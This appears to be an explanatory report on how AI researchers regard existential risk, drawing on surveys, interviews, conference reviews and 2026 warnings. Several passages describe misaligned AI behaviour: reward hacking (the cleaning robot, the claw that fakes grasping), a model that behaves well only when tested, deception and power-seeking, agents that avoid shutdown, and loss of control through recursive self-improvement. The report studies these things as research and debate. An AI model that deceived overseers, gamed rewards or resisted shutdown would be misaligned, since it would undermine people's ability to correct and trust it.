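Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The interviews are evidence against this as a general explanation. Gates explained the alignment argument to everyone, and 40 of the 95 people who responded never accepted it. Many gave specific reasons, such as confidence in testing, that someone who knows the literature well could still find convincing.

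### Gender and region

Evidence about gender is mixed. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, women were more likely than respondents as a whole to find an AI catastrophe plausible. Women expected less extreme outcomes in ESPAI, but Grace and colleagues do not report the size of the difference. The two results are compatible, because a woman can find a catastrophe plausible and still give it a low probability. Neither survey establishes whether women in the field worry more or less about extinction than men do.

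ESPAI recorded where respondents had studied as undergraduates, which is a rough guide to where they grew up. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. On the question with five outcomes, however, their median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for those who had studied in North America, and their median for "extremely good" was higher, at 15% compared with 10%.

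*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an informal reanalysis of the 2022 ESPAI, found instead that people who had studied in North America were the most worried. The 2023 result is more reliable because far more people took part, but the difference reversed within 16 months, so it is a poor basis for theories about national cultures.

### Seniority

Researchers who have been in their field longer are slightly less worried. The table, from Grace and colleagues, shows the share of each group who in 2023 saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The groups overlap, since someone with 20 years' experience also counts among those with 10 or more.

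| Group | Share giving 5% or more |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years | 51% |
| At least 20 years | 48% |
| At least 100 citations | 62% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |

In the reanalysis of the 2022 data, people with five years' experience or less were also more worried. Even so, nearly half of the veterans gave 5% or more, and the most cited researchers gave much the same answers as everyone else. Veterans may be less worried because they remember earlier cycles of hype, because they have more invested in the field, or because newcomers chose AI when it was already advancing quickly. The surveys did not test any of these explanations.

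Academic prestige may work in the opposite direction. Among the interviewees, Gates found that people at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 in size. Those who accepted them also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written. But the analysis compared many characteristics and answers without correcting for the number of comparisons. In one version, 17 of more than 360 correlations passed the usual test of significance, when about 18 would be expected by chance. The university result was the strongest of the 17, but it needs confirmation from another sample.

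### Subfield

The interviews give some support to the assumption that researchers who train AI systems to act worry more than those who train them to recognise pictures. Among reinforcement learning researchers, 30% did not accept the alignment argument, compared with 57% of computer vision researchers. This may be because reinforcement learning researchers regularly see programs earn rewards in unintended ways. That explanation is conjecture, because nobody compared the interviewees' experience of such failures with their opinions.

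Each of these two groups had only 19 people, and the results also depended on how the analysts assigned people to subfields. The share of deep learning researchers who failed to accept the argument was 35% when the analysts classified people by their online profiles and 55% when they used people's own descriptions of their work. Gates calls the subfield data "chaotic" and does not trust most of it. The published 2023 ESPAI results do not break down risk estimates by subfield, although the survey asked respondents which area they had worked in longest.

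### Career interests

Critics on each side suspect the other of self-interest. AI researchers owe their jobs and reputations to progress in AI, which gives them a reason to play down its dangers, while safety researchers would lose funding if the dangers proved imaginary. None of these surveys measured whether such interests influence people's opinions, and the indirect evidence is weak. Veterans' lower concern fits the suspicion about AI researchers, but it also fits the other explanations above. Company researchers might seem to have more to lose from restrictions on AI than university researchers, yet both groups gave the same median for extinction in 2023. In Field's survey, industry respondents rejected the claim that safety work wastes time more firmly than academics did (an average of 1.86 against 2.29), but only about 14 respondents were from industry.

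In the interviews, 55 researchers discussed whether they wanted to work on alignment themselves. Three already worked on it and 13 were potentially interested. The interviewer tended not to raise the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so these figures probably overstate interest across the field. Researchers who declined often said they had other skills and priorities, or would first need to see the problem in existing systems. Gates found that people wanted specific problems close to their current research, which suggests that a researcher can accept the argument and still have no practical way to act on it.

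Researchers' stated interest in alignment research was a poor guide to what they did later. None of the 13 who were potentially interested later reported doing anything new at work because of the interview. The 12 people who did had all either said no to alignment research or not answered the question.

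## How have the main conferences received papers and workshops about existential risk?

The main conferences have accepted plenty of work by people who fear human extinction from AI, much of it written to be useful to readers who do not share that fear. Papers that argue openly about extinction fit less easily, and ICML did not open a track that suits them until 2024. Similarly, many of the researchers Gates interviewed would work on alignment only if someone offered them a specific problem close to their own research.

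### What reviewers look for

A workshop is the easiest place to present a paper about existential risk at a main conference, because the workshop's organisers choose the theme, write the call for papers and find the reviewers. They can ask for papers on extinction if they want them. The main track and the position-paper track have fixed rules, and ICML (2026) gives reviewers a different form for each.

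| | Main track | Position-paper track |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper should offer | A new result, method or insight | A clear position on a machine learning topic, stated in the title |
| Qualities rated from 1 to 4 | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality | Support, significance, discussion potential, clarity of argument, related work |
| Typical support for claims | Proofs or experiments | Reasoning, with evidence where appropriate |
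| Opposing views | No special section | A compulsory section on credible opposing views |
| Reviewer's own opinion of the claim | No specific rule | Reviewers must not comment on whether they agree |

ICML tells main-track reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so an urgent subject cannot make up for thin evidence. This makes it difficult to write about AI systems that do not exist. A researcher who believes that a system cleverer than people would hide its aims until nobody could stop it cannot test that belief directly. For the main track, she could train a small model to behave well only when it detects a test, and reviewers could check her methods and statistics. They could also fairly object if she drew conclusions about human extinction from the small model alone.

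In the position track, a researcher could draw that conclusion if she argued for each step and answered people who expect testing to catch the system. Reviewers should recommend her paper if it is well argued, even if they find the worry preposterous. The same rules apply to sceptics, who have to present the case for concern in a form its supporters would recognise.

Authors can also mention existential risk in papers on other subjects. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, covering ethical questions and likely effects on society. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. ICML still asks its main-track reviewers whether authors have discussed possible harm to society, and says that candour should count in an author's favour. Neither conference requires authors or reviewers to consider extinction. An author who has to name a harm can choose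 bias or unemployment, so these statements are a poor guide to what researchers fear most.

### Workshops from 2016 to 2026

The early workshops were about reliability. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at ICML in 2016, was about when people could trust a system that had worked well in the past to keep doing so. It covered how systems could withstand, detect and adapt to changed conditions, with self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. Researchers could present work there whether they feared superintelligence or thought the fear absurd.

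AAAI first hosted the SafeAI workshop in 2019 and repeated it in later years. The workshop brought AI researchers together with safety engineers, whose methods come from industries such as aviation. Its programme dealt largely with nearer-term concerns, but its organisers included people concerned about long-term risks, such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

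The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022 was more open about the subject. It invited analyses of existential risk alongside research on robustness, monitoring and alignment. The workshop took place days after ChatGPT's release, but the organisers had issued the call for papers months earlier, so the release cannot explain the invitation. The organisers included Dan Hendrycks, who would organise the extinction statement the following spring, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also helped to organise the 2016 workshop at ICML. The change in wording therefore came partly from the same small group, who now felt able to name the risk at the field's largest conference. The new wording is weaker evidence of how the thousands of other attendees regarded the risk.

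In April 2026, ICLR hosted the Workshop on AI with Recursive Self-Improvement, which took up one of the oldest ideas in the debate, AI systems that design better AI systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) mistakenly names ICML as the host. The conference's own page shows that it was ICLR, and Field gives the host correctly in a later article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026).

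Field takes the workshop as a sign that the topic is gaining ground in academia. That is true of self-improvement as a research topic, but the organisers did not present it mainly as a danger. ICLR (2026) describes the central question as how to build the foundations for "powerful and reliable self-improving AI systems". The description mentions governing such systems as well as designing and evaluating them. On the workshop's site, the organisers wrote that recursive self-improvement was "no longer a speculative vision" and was becoming a concrete systems problem. They thought the field lacked principled methods.

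The programme matches that description. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers, including four chosen for talks and 21 given a lesser distinction. Most of the titles near the top of the list are about methods, such as training a language model by having it play against itself, or having AI agents propose research ideas and test them by running code. One paper is about agents that improve their own academic presentations. Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Chelsea Finn of Stanford, both prominent robotics researchers, gave invited talks.

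At the workshop, "self-improvement" also covers more modest abilities than it does in arguments about extinction. A program that rewrites its own prompts after a mistake qualifies, even if it never designs a successor. Some of the workshop's papers are steps towards the accelerating process that Bengio fears, but others have little to do with it.

By 2026 a main conference was treating AI self-improvement, a central premise of the worry about existential risk, as a normal research topic, but researchers could work on it without accepting the conclusion that people might lose control. They might study self-improving systems because they think the systems are dangerous, because they think they are useful, or because they find the problems interesting, and readers can't tell which from the list of accepted papers.

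### How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" changed the subject

Safety researchers had been recasting the worry as ordinary engineering for ten years by then. The best-known example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a preprint of June 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt and three others at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and divided the subject into five problems. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

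- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the quickest route goes through it.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or stops looking.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot needs to know which objects are rubbish, but its owner has no time to answer a question about each one.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop near an electrical socket.
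- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned to clean factories, and some of its habits are dangerous in an office.

Each problem has a counterpart in the argument about extinction. A robot that breaks a vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase is a small version of a superhuman system that damages everything its objective leaves out. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative. This directly conceded a point to the sceptics of the time. It was also a good answer to Andrew Ng, who had complained the year before that he did not know how to work productively on the problem.

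This reframing gave researchers something to measure. For example, a doctoral student could build a simulated room, count the vases an AI agent broke, change the training method and count again. The student, her supervisor and her reviewers did not need a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

It also led to useful technology. In 2017 two of its authors, Amodei and Paul Christiano, and four colleagues published a method at NIPS for training systems when people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot write it down. A person repeatedly watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. The system learns to predict these choices and trains itself to behave in ways it predicts the person would prefer. The researchers used this to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions.

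Critics who disagree about most other things distrust this success. An essay in the technology magazine Reboot argues that alignment research is poorly equipped to address the widespread and acute suffering that AI might cause. It says researchers are solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for" instead of the problem of extinction. On this view, the language of safety makes what is largely product development seem morally important.

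The second criticism comes from Nielsen (2025), who takes existential risk very seriously. *ASI existential risk* argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A system that does what its users ask is much easier to sell, so better alignment brings in money for the next, more powerful system. Nielsen also thinks the focus on machines that escape control has misled people, because many find a rogue machine implausible and so wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence would give great power to whoever has it and make dangerous technologies much easier to develop. A perfectly obedient cleaning robot would not reduce that danger. Some philosophers go further and argue that humanity may need a permanent ban on research into advanced AI.

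Both criticisms are aimed at alignment research in general, and ChatGPT is a good example to support either one. They are less persuasive against the rest of the 2016 list. Work on side effects or safe exploration has not obviously helped sell many products, and anyone who wants to prevent extinction will need to solve such problems anyway. But the recasting did hide authors' motives, because a paper on side effects reads much the same whether its author worries about extinction or about robots damaging furniture. Counting safety papers therefore overstates how many authors worry about extinction, while counting only those that mention extinction misses some of the most worried people in the field.

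### What reviewers made of three safety papers

In 2016, NIPS published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Russell and three Berkeley colleagues. The paper opens with the need for autonomous systems to "pose no unwarranted risks" and proposes a formal definition of the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players earn the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is at the start.

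This changes how the human should behave. Earlier methods assumed that she would do the task as well as she could while the robot watched. In the game, she may do better by teaching the robot. If she likes both coffee and tea but prefers coffee, walking straight to the coffee is the best way to get a drink, but the robot learns nothing about tea from it. A detour past the tea takes her a little longer but makes the robot more useful to her later.

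NIPS accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016. Four reviewers' comments appear with the paper. One wanted experiments with real data. Another liked the framework but found some proofs "a bit hand wavy" and the theoretical results rather straightforward. A third thought the theory was not particularly deep and complained that the first example did not appear until the sixth page. The fourth considered one proof either wrong or unclear, and doubted the paper's overall contribution. None of them objected to the paper's motive, mentioned catastrophe or called the work speculative. The closest any of them came to discussing catastrophe was to ask for more explanation of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, because some readers might not know the story.

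Two papers at NeurIPS in 2020 took up the first problem on the 2016 list. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Alex Turner and his colleagues tested a penalty on actions that change what an agent would be able to achieve if it had some other goal. In simplified form, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* becomes:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, nothing)|

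*R* is the ordinary reward. *Q* measures how well the agent could do at the other goal, and the penalty is λ times the difference in *Q* between taking the action and doing nothing. Suppose running through a vase earns a reward of 1 but lowers *Q* from 5 to 2. If λ is 0.5, the agent's total is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. If walking round the vase earns 0.9 and leaves *Q* at 5, there is no penalty and the total is 0.9. The bars around the difference mean that gains in *Q* are penalised as much as losses, so the same penalty would in principle discourage a system from acquiring great power.

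The team chose the other goal at random and tried the method on four tasks in SafeLife, a set of simulated environments for studying side effects. The method matched or beat a standard training method on reward and caused much less damage. One reviewer raised their score from 7 to 8 after what they called a strong rebuttal. In a summary of the reviewers' discussion, NeurIPS's area chair reported that they all found the experiments significant and novel. But they thought the theory was unclear and added little to the paper, and someone suggested dropping it to make room for detail about the experiments.

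The second paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), had a similar reception. Some reviewers worried that it tested its method only in grid worlds, which are simple simulations laid out like a chessboard, and that the method required simplistic rewards and actions with fully predictable results. After the authors clarified some points and proposed changes, the reviewers agreed to accept the paper.

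These complaints are about rigour and realism. Authors in any subfield receive similar ones, and the authors here could address them. The three papers are still weak evidence that reviewers welcome the subject of existential risk, because reviewers had to accept very little about it to see value in the papers. For example, a reviewer who thinks AI could never cause human extinction might still want robots that avoid breaking vases.

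### Power-seeking as a theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) came much closer to the disputed argument than earlier main-track papers had. They begin their abstract by noting that some researchers "speculate" that intelligent agents would have an incentive to seek resources and power. They then try to support this claim mathematically, using the same kind of model that Russell had used for his coffee-fetching robot in 2019. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight, a distinction for papers that the conference wants to highlight.

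In a simple example, an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown, which is permanent, and the other lets it choose among three other permanent outcomes. The agent's goal is unspecified, so its reward for each of the four outcomes is drawn at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent should avoid shutdown for three quarters of the possible reward functions. With *n* outcomes on the second path, that share is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% when *n* is 99.

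The agent avoids shutdown simply because most of the reward functions it might have favour some other outcome. Turner and his colleagues proved results of this kind for a broad class of environments with certain symmetries. In the example, the symmetry is that swapping the rewards of two outcomes turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours something else.

This mathematical model of power-seeking, like others, proves less than it seems to, because it concerns agents that behave optimally and counts reward functions as if designers picked them at random. Much of the criticism on this point came from people who care about alignment. In an early draft, the authors concluded from a theorem that far-sighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources, but in a later version they presented this only as a conjecture. One reader of the drafts urged people not to cite the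 paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, even if a leading conference accepted it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad later questioned how far such theorems bear on the likelihood of an existential catastrophe.

Turner became one of the harshest critics of this work. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about closely related results, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought its picture of what rewards do in training was badly unrealistic. He preferred a follow-up paper that he and a co-author had published at NeurIPS in 2022, which no longer assumed optimal behaviour. Its abstract states that the kind of training it studies may eventually produce real agents that seek power over humans.

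NeurIPS accepted two papers on the subject in successive years, and the second explicitly names the danger. Reviewers could check the theorems in both papers, but checking a proof does not show that it applies to real systems. The assumptions that made the first theorem provable also made it a poor guide to those systems.

### One paper, a rejection and an acceptance

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue, without proving a theorem, that systems much more capable than today's best models but trained in a similar way could learn to deceive the people who reward them, develop goals of their own that carry over to new situations, and seek power as a means to those goals.

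"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" supports each step of its argument with examples from existing models. In one experiment, a simulated claw learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A language model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French, which suggests it had learned something more general than its training task. Neither example is alarming, and the argument depends on how such tendencies would develop in far more capable systems.

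*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, by Ngo and colleagues, first appeared in August 2022. That version stated that without substantial preventive action, artificial general intelligence systems "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. By December 2022 the paper had a new section for readers who might think the whole approach too speculative to be productive. The version that ICLR published in 2024 stated that these systems "could" learn to act deceptively.

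According to a sympathetic commentator's second-hand account, reviewers liked an earlier submission of one paper about existential risk, but the chair overruled them and rejected it as "too speculative". ICLR later accepted the paper, a self-described position paper, for its main proceedings.

The same commentator thought the paper deserved serious academic discussion but contained too little argument that training would produce goals of enormous scope. An AI system would need such goals to threaten civilisation. A parent can want money for their children without wanting all the money in the world, and an AI system that runs a shop might try to get more stock without trying to control the economy.

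The commentator and the chair raised different objections. "Too speculative" is an objection to a paper's subject, and no revision can fully meet it while the systems in question do not exist. A missing step is an objection to the argument, which authors can meet by supplying a theory or further evidence, or by claiming less. Authors who are told their work is too speculative may conclude that the topic is unwelcome at the conference.

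Conferences also reject papers about other subjects against the reviewers' wishes. At ICLR in 2023, accepted papers had a mean reviewer score of 6.6 and rejected ones 4.6, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*. The two groups overlapped widely, since at least one rejected paper averaged 7.2 and at least one accepted paper only 4.0. Many papers also fail at one conference and succeed at the next after revision, so this history alone doesn't show that the paper overcame prejudice. The chair's reason makes the case interesting, but one chair's reason doesn't establish a conference policy.

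### The position-paper tracks

ICML opened its position-paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Reviewers in these tracks judge whether a paper's reasoning supports its claim and whether it would start a useful discussion, so being speculative counts less against it. ICML publishes position papers in the same proceedings as its technical papers, so they can help an academic's career in much the same way.

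In 2025 ICML accepted *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, whose six authors include the machine learning professors David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues argue that people could lose control through many small improvements in AI, none of them alarming in itself, rather than through the sudden takeover that most discussions of AI safety concern. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army has to keep them reasonably content. If AI fills all these roles, the government can ignore its citizens, and elections may not be enough to restore their influence.

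At the same meeting, *Position: AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argued that AI safety had become too narrow. It described the field's current priorities as filtering harmful content, preventing manipulation and eliminating existential risks in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It called these concerns "pressing" but urged more attention to AI's effects on jobs, and proposed comprehensive support for workers during the transition. ICML gave the paper an Outstanding Position Paper award and a talk in a session on AI regulation and safety.

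ICML's reviewers must not comment on whether they agree with a position, and the conference published both papers in one volume, so the award does not mean that it sided with people who consider existential risk a distraction. The two papers are also closer than their titles suggest, since both start from AI replacing human labour. Hazra and her colleagues worry about the loss of meaningful work and human agency. Kulveit and his colleagues ask what happens to people's political and economic power once nobody needs their work, and both groups would welcome a policy that kept people economically necessary.

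Existential risk was still on ICML's programme in July 2026. One paper concerned open-ended AI systems, which keep developing beyond what their designers planned for. It argued that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be adequate for such systems, and that researchers should examine problems such as loss of control before anyone deploys these systems on a large scale.

Position tracks have made it possible to publish an explicit argument about extinction at a main conference without presenting it as research on a more ordinary problem, such as the safety of cleaning robots. They could also make it easier for main-track reviewers to reject such papers by saying they belong in the position track. That would often be good advice, but if it became routine, main-track reviewers would seldom have to assess the case for existential risk.

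### How to test for bias

These cases cannot show whether the main conferences are biased for or against work on existential risk, because people remember the surprising ones and the public record is skewed. ICML publishes the reviews of every accepted paper, but those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Authors who feel wronged have the most reason to agree, so their papers are probably overrepresented among the public rejections.

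ICLR is a better place to look, because it also makes the reviews of rejected papers public. A researcher could collect its submissions from several years and have people who did not know the decisions pick out those that discuss existential risk openly. She would then match each one with a paper from the same year and subfield that makes a similar kind of argument about something else. For example, she should compare an essay about extinction that has no experiments with other essays that have none, since reviewers may dislike all such essays equally.

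Showing that a conference accepts papers on existential risk less often than comparable papers would take far more than two or three famous cases. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 7,304 submissions and 2,260 acceptances, a rate of about 31%. If the true rate for papers on existential risk were 21%, a researcher would need about 300 of them, and 300 matched papers, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

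Authors withdrew 1,655 of the 2024 submissions, presumably often after seeing poor reviews. Excluding them would make the overall acceptance rate appear to be 40%. It would also distort a comparison between papers about extinction and other papers if authors who write about extinction withdraw more or less readily than others.

She should also examine the scores and the final decisions separately. Reviewers who dislike the subject would give its papers lower scores, and comparing papers with equal scores would hide that bias. A chair who dislikes the subject might reject papers that reviewers had scored well, as seems to have happened to Ngo and his colleagues, and only that comparison would reveal it. Coding the text of the reviews would show whether papers on extinction attract more complaints about speculation or more complaints about missing evidence.

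Even careful matching can't rule out that the papers on one subject are worse, but an experiment could. A conference would take a set of technical safety papers and prepare two versions of each, identical except for the introduction. One version would present the work as a step towards preventing human extinction, and the other as a way to make software more reliable. Reviewers would receive one version at random. Because the methods and results would be the same, any consistent gap in the scores would have to come from the mention of extinction. Conferences have experimented on their reviewing before. In 2014, NIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently to measure how often they disagreed.

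## Do academics and AI company researchers now see the risk differently?

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents from companies and from universities gave the same median probability of extinction. In interviews two years later, company and university researchers differed on the narrower question of whether AI systems that do AI research will set off runaway progress. In 2026, company employees gave the loudest warnings about such progress.

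### Interviews with 25 researchers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students. The other five worked at other companies or non-profits.

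The interviews were about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI's recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating until it no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only five did not, so at least four of the nine academics did. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automation would amplify every other danger. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand it or respond.

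Sixteen people expressed scepticism about explosive growth at some point, so at least eleven both doubted it and ranked the automation of AI research among the worst risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

Most company researchers saw a clear path from existing methods to automated AI research. Academics were more sceptical, and more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

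The two groups also described very different conversations at work. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improvement and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One company researcher thought academics avoided it because they feared losing funding, and a professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". Such first-hand testimony about reputation is scarce for the 2010s. However, it describes what people expect to happen, and none of the published quotations mentions a lost grant or job.

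### How much 25 interviews can show

With seven company researchers and nine academics, even a large gap could be due to chance. Suppose six of the seven and four of the nine had seen a clear path to automated research. If the two groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

The interviewees were not a random sample either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found 15 of the participants through papers and workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations. An AI safety training programme funded the study and supplied some of the contacts. The academics who took part had therefore probably thought more about self-improving AI than most of their colleagues, and a typical professor might be more sceptical. But the team also sought out critics, which could have made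 the group more sceptical.

Some of the gap between companies and universities may be a gap between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, because most of the frontier companies are based in Silicon Valley. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and that people on Chinese social media thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. Interviewees with European experience also contrasted their surroundings with Silicon Valley. But ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia were, if anything, more worried about extinction, which is a reason to be cautious about explanations based on national culture.

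The study is therefore good evidence of how each side describes the disagreement, but it can't establish how large the gap is. It is also more than a year old, and academics have since seen AI prove famous conjectures.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. A researcher who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely could sign to have the option of slowing down later.

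GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the public list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,134 signatories on 28 July. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Across the whole list, 267 signatories were anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 by September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

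Who signed matters more to how seriously the worry is taken than how many signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Field reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also formally endorsed the text. In 2023, few people at the leading companies had signed the pause letter. Three years later, OpenAI or Anthropic employees who said they feared losing control of self-improving AI were repeating their company's official position, while a doctoral student with the same fear still expected ridicule.

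Because the statement was for company employees, the absence of other academics isn't evidence of what they thought. Some signatories had ties to both companies and universities. Dawn Song signed as a vice president at Meta, and two months later listed the University of California, Berkeley, as her affiliation on an academic warning about the same danger.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, announced he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

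In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press "to sound sensible". If he is right, company researchers' public statements understate their private concern.

Several insiders supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who posted his estimate of the extinction risk in reply, and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Nolan reports that Marks wrote, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In ESPAI, by contrast, veterans were slightly less worried than newcomers. Marks was giving his impression of his own industry, and nobody has published a survey of company staff that could test it. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according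 to *I Agree With Jacob*, a technology blog post by paddo (2026).

Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed that many researchers think the systems they are building could kill everyone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him among seven insiders who issued warnings within four days. Turner had come to harshly criticize his own theorems about power-seeking, so researchers can reject one well-known argument for the danger and still take the danger seriously.

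Seven insiders are a tiny share of the thousands of people who work at these companies, and those who disagreed had less reason to post. Coxon also described different outlooks at the two firms. He thought people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understood the risk but were "locked in a race to get there first".

### The September warning about an intelligence explosion

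*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the year's most detailed warning, was written mostly by academics. Thirteen of its 22 authors list a university, and about nine of those work in computer science or machine learning, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

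An explosion, in the paper's sense, would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Whether this happens depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1, because the growing difficulty then outweighs the added workforce.

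Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop this acceleration, as could tasks that are hard to automate or training runs that take months. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they do not think productivity gains have yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

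The authors say that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and governments to develop ways to constrain automated research. They mention extinction only as the most extreme possible result of losing control, and give no probability for it. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they consider such an explosion far from certain.

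This is strong evidence that eminent academics take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that the worry is spreading. Seven of the 22 had already co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, and Barto had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Horvitz, by contrast, signed the AAAI presidents' letter in 2023, which listed AI's dangers without mentioning loss of control. Three years later he put his name to a paper that treats loss of control as a central risk.

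The authors were not a purely academic group with an independent view, either. Anton Korinek, an economist, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Ben Bariach, who lists Oxford, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a Microsoft employee. The paper also relies heavily on company data. For example, it cites Anthropic's report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

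### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, academics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* alongside campaigners, writers and technology executives. The Center for AI Safety organised it as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger, using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and weakening its safety pledges.

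The published list of 92 signatories includes 45 people with a current or emeritus university post. Only about ten of those work in AI or computer science, among them Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study. The other academics are mostly philosophers, mathematicians, lawyers and scientists from other fields, so the list is little evidence of what machine learning academics think.

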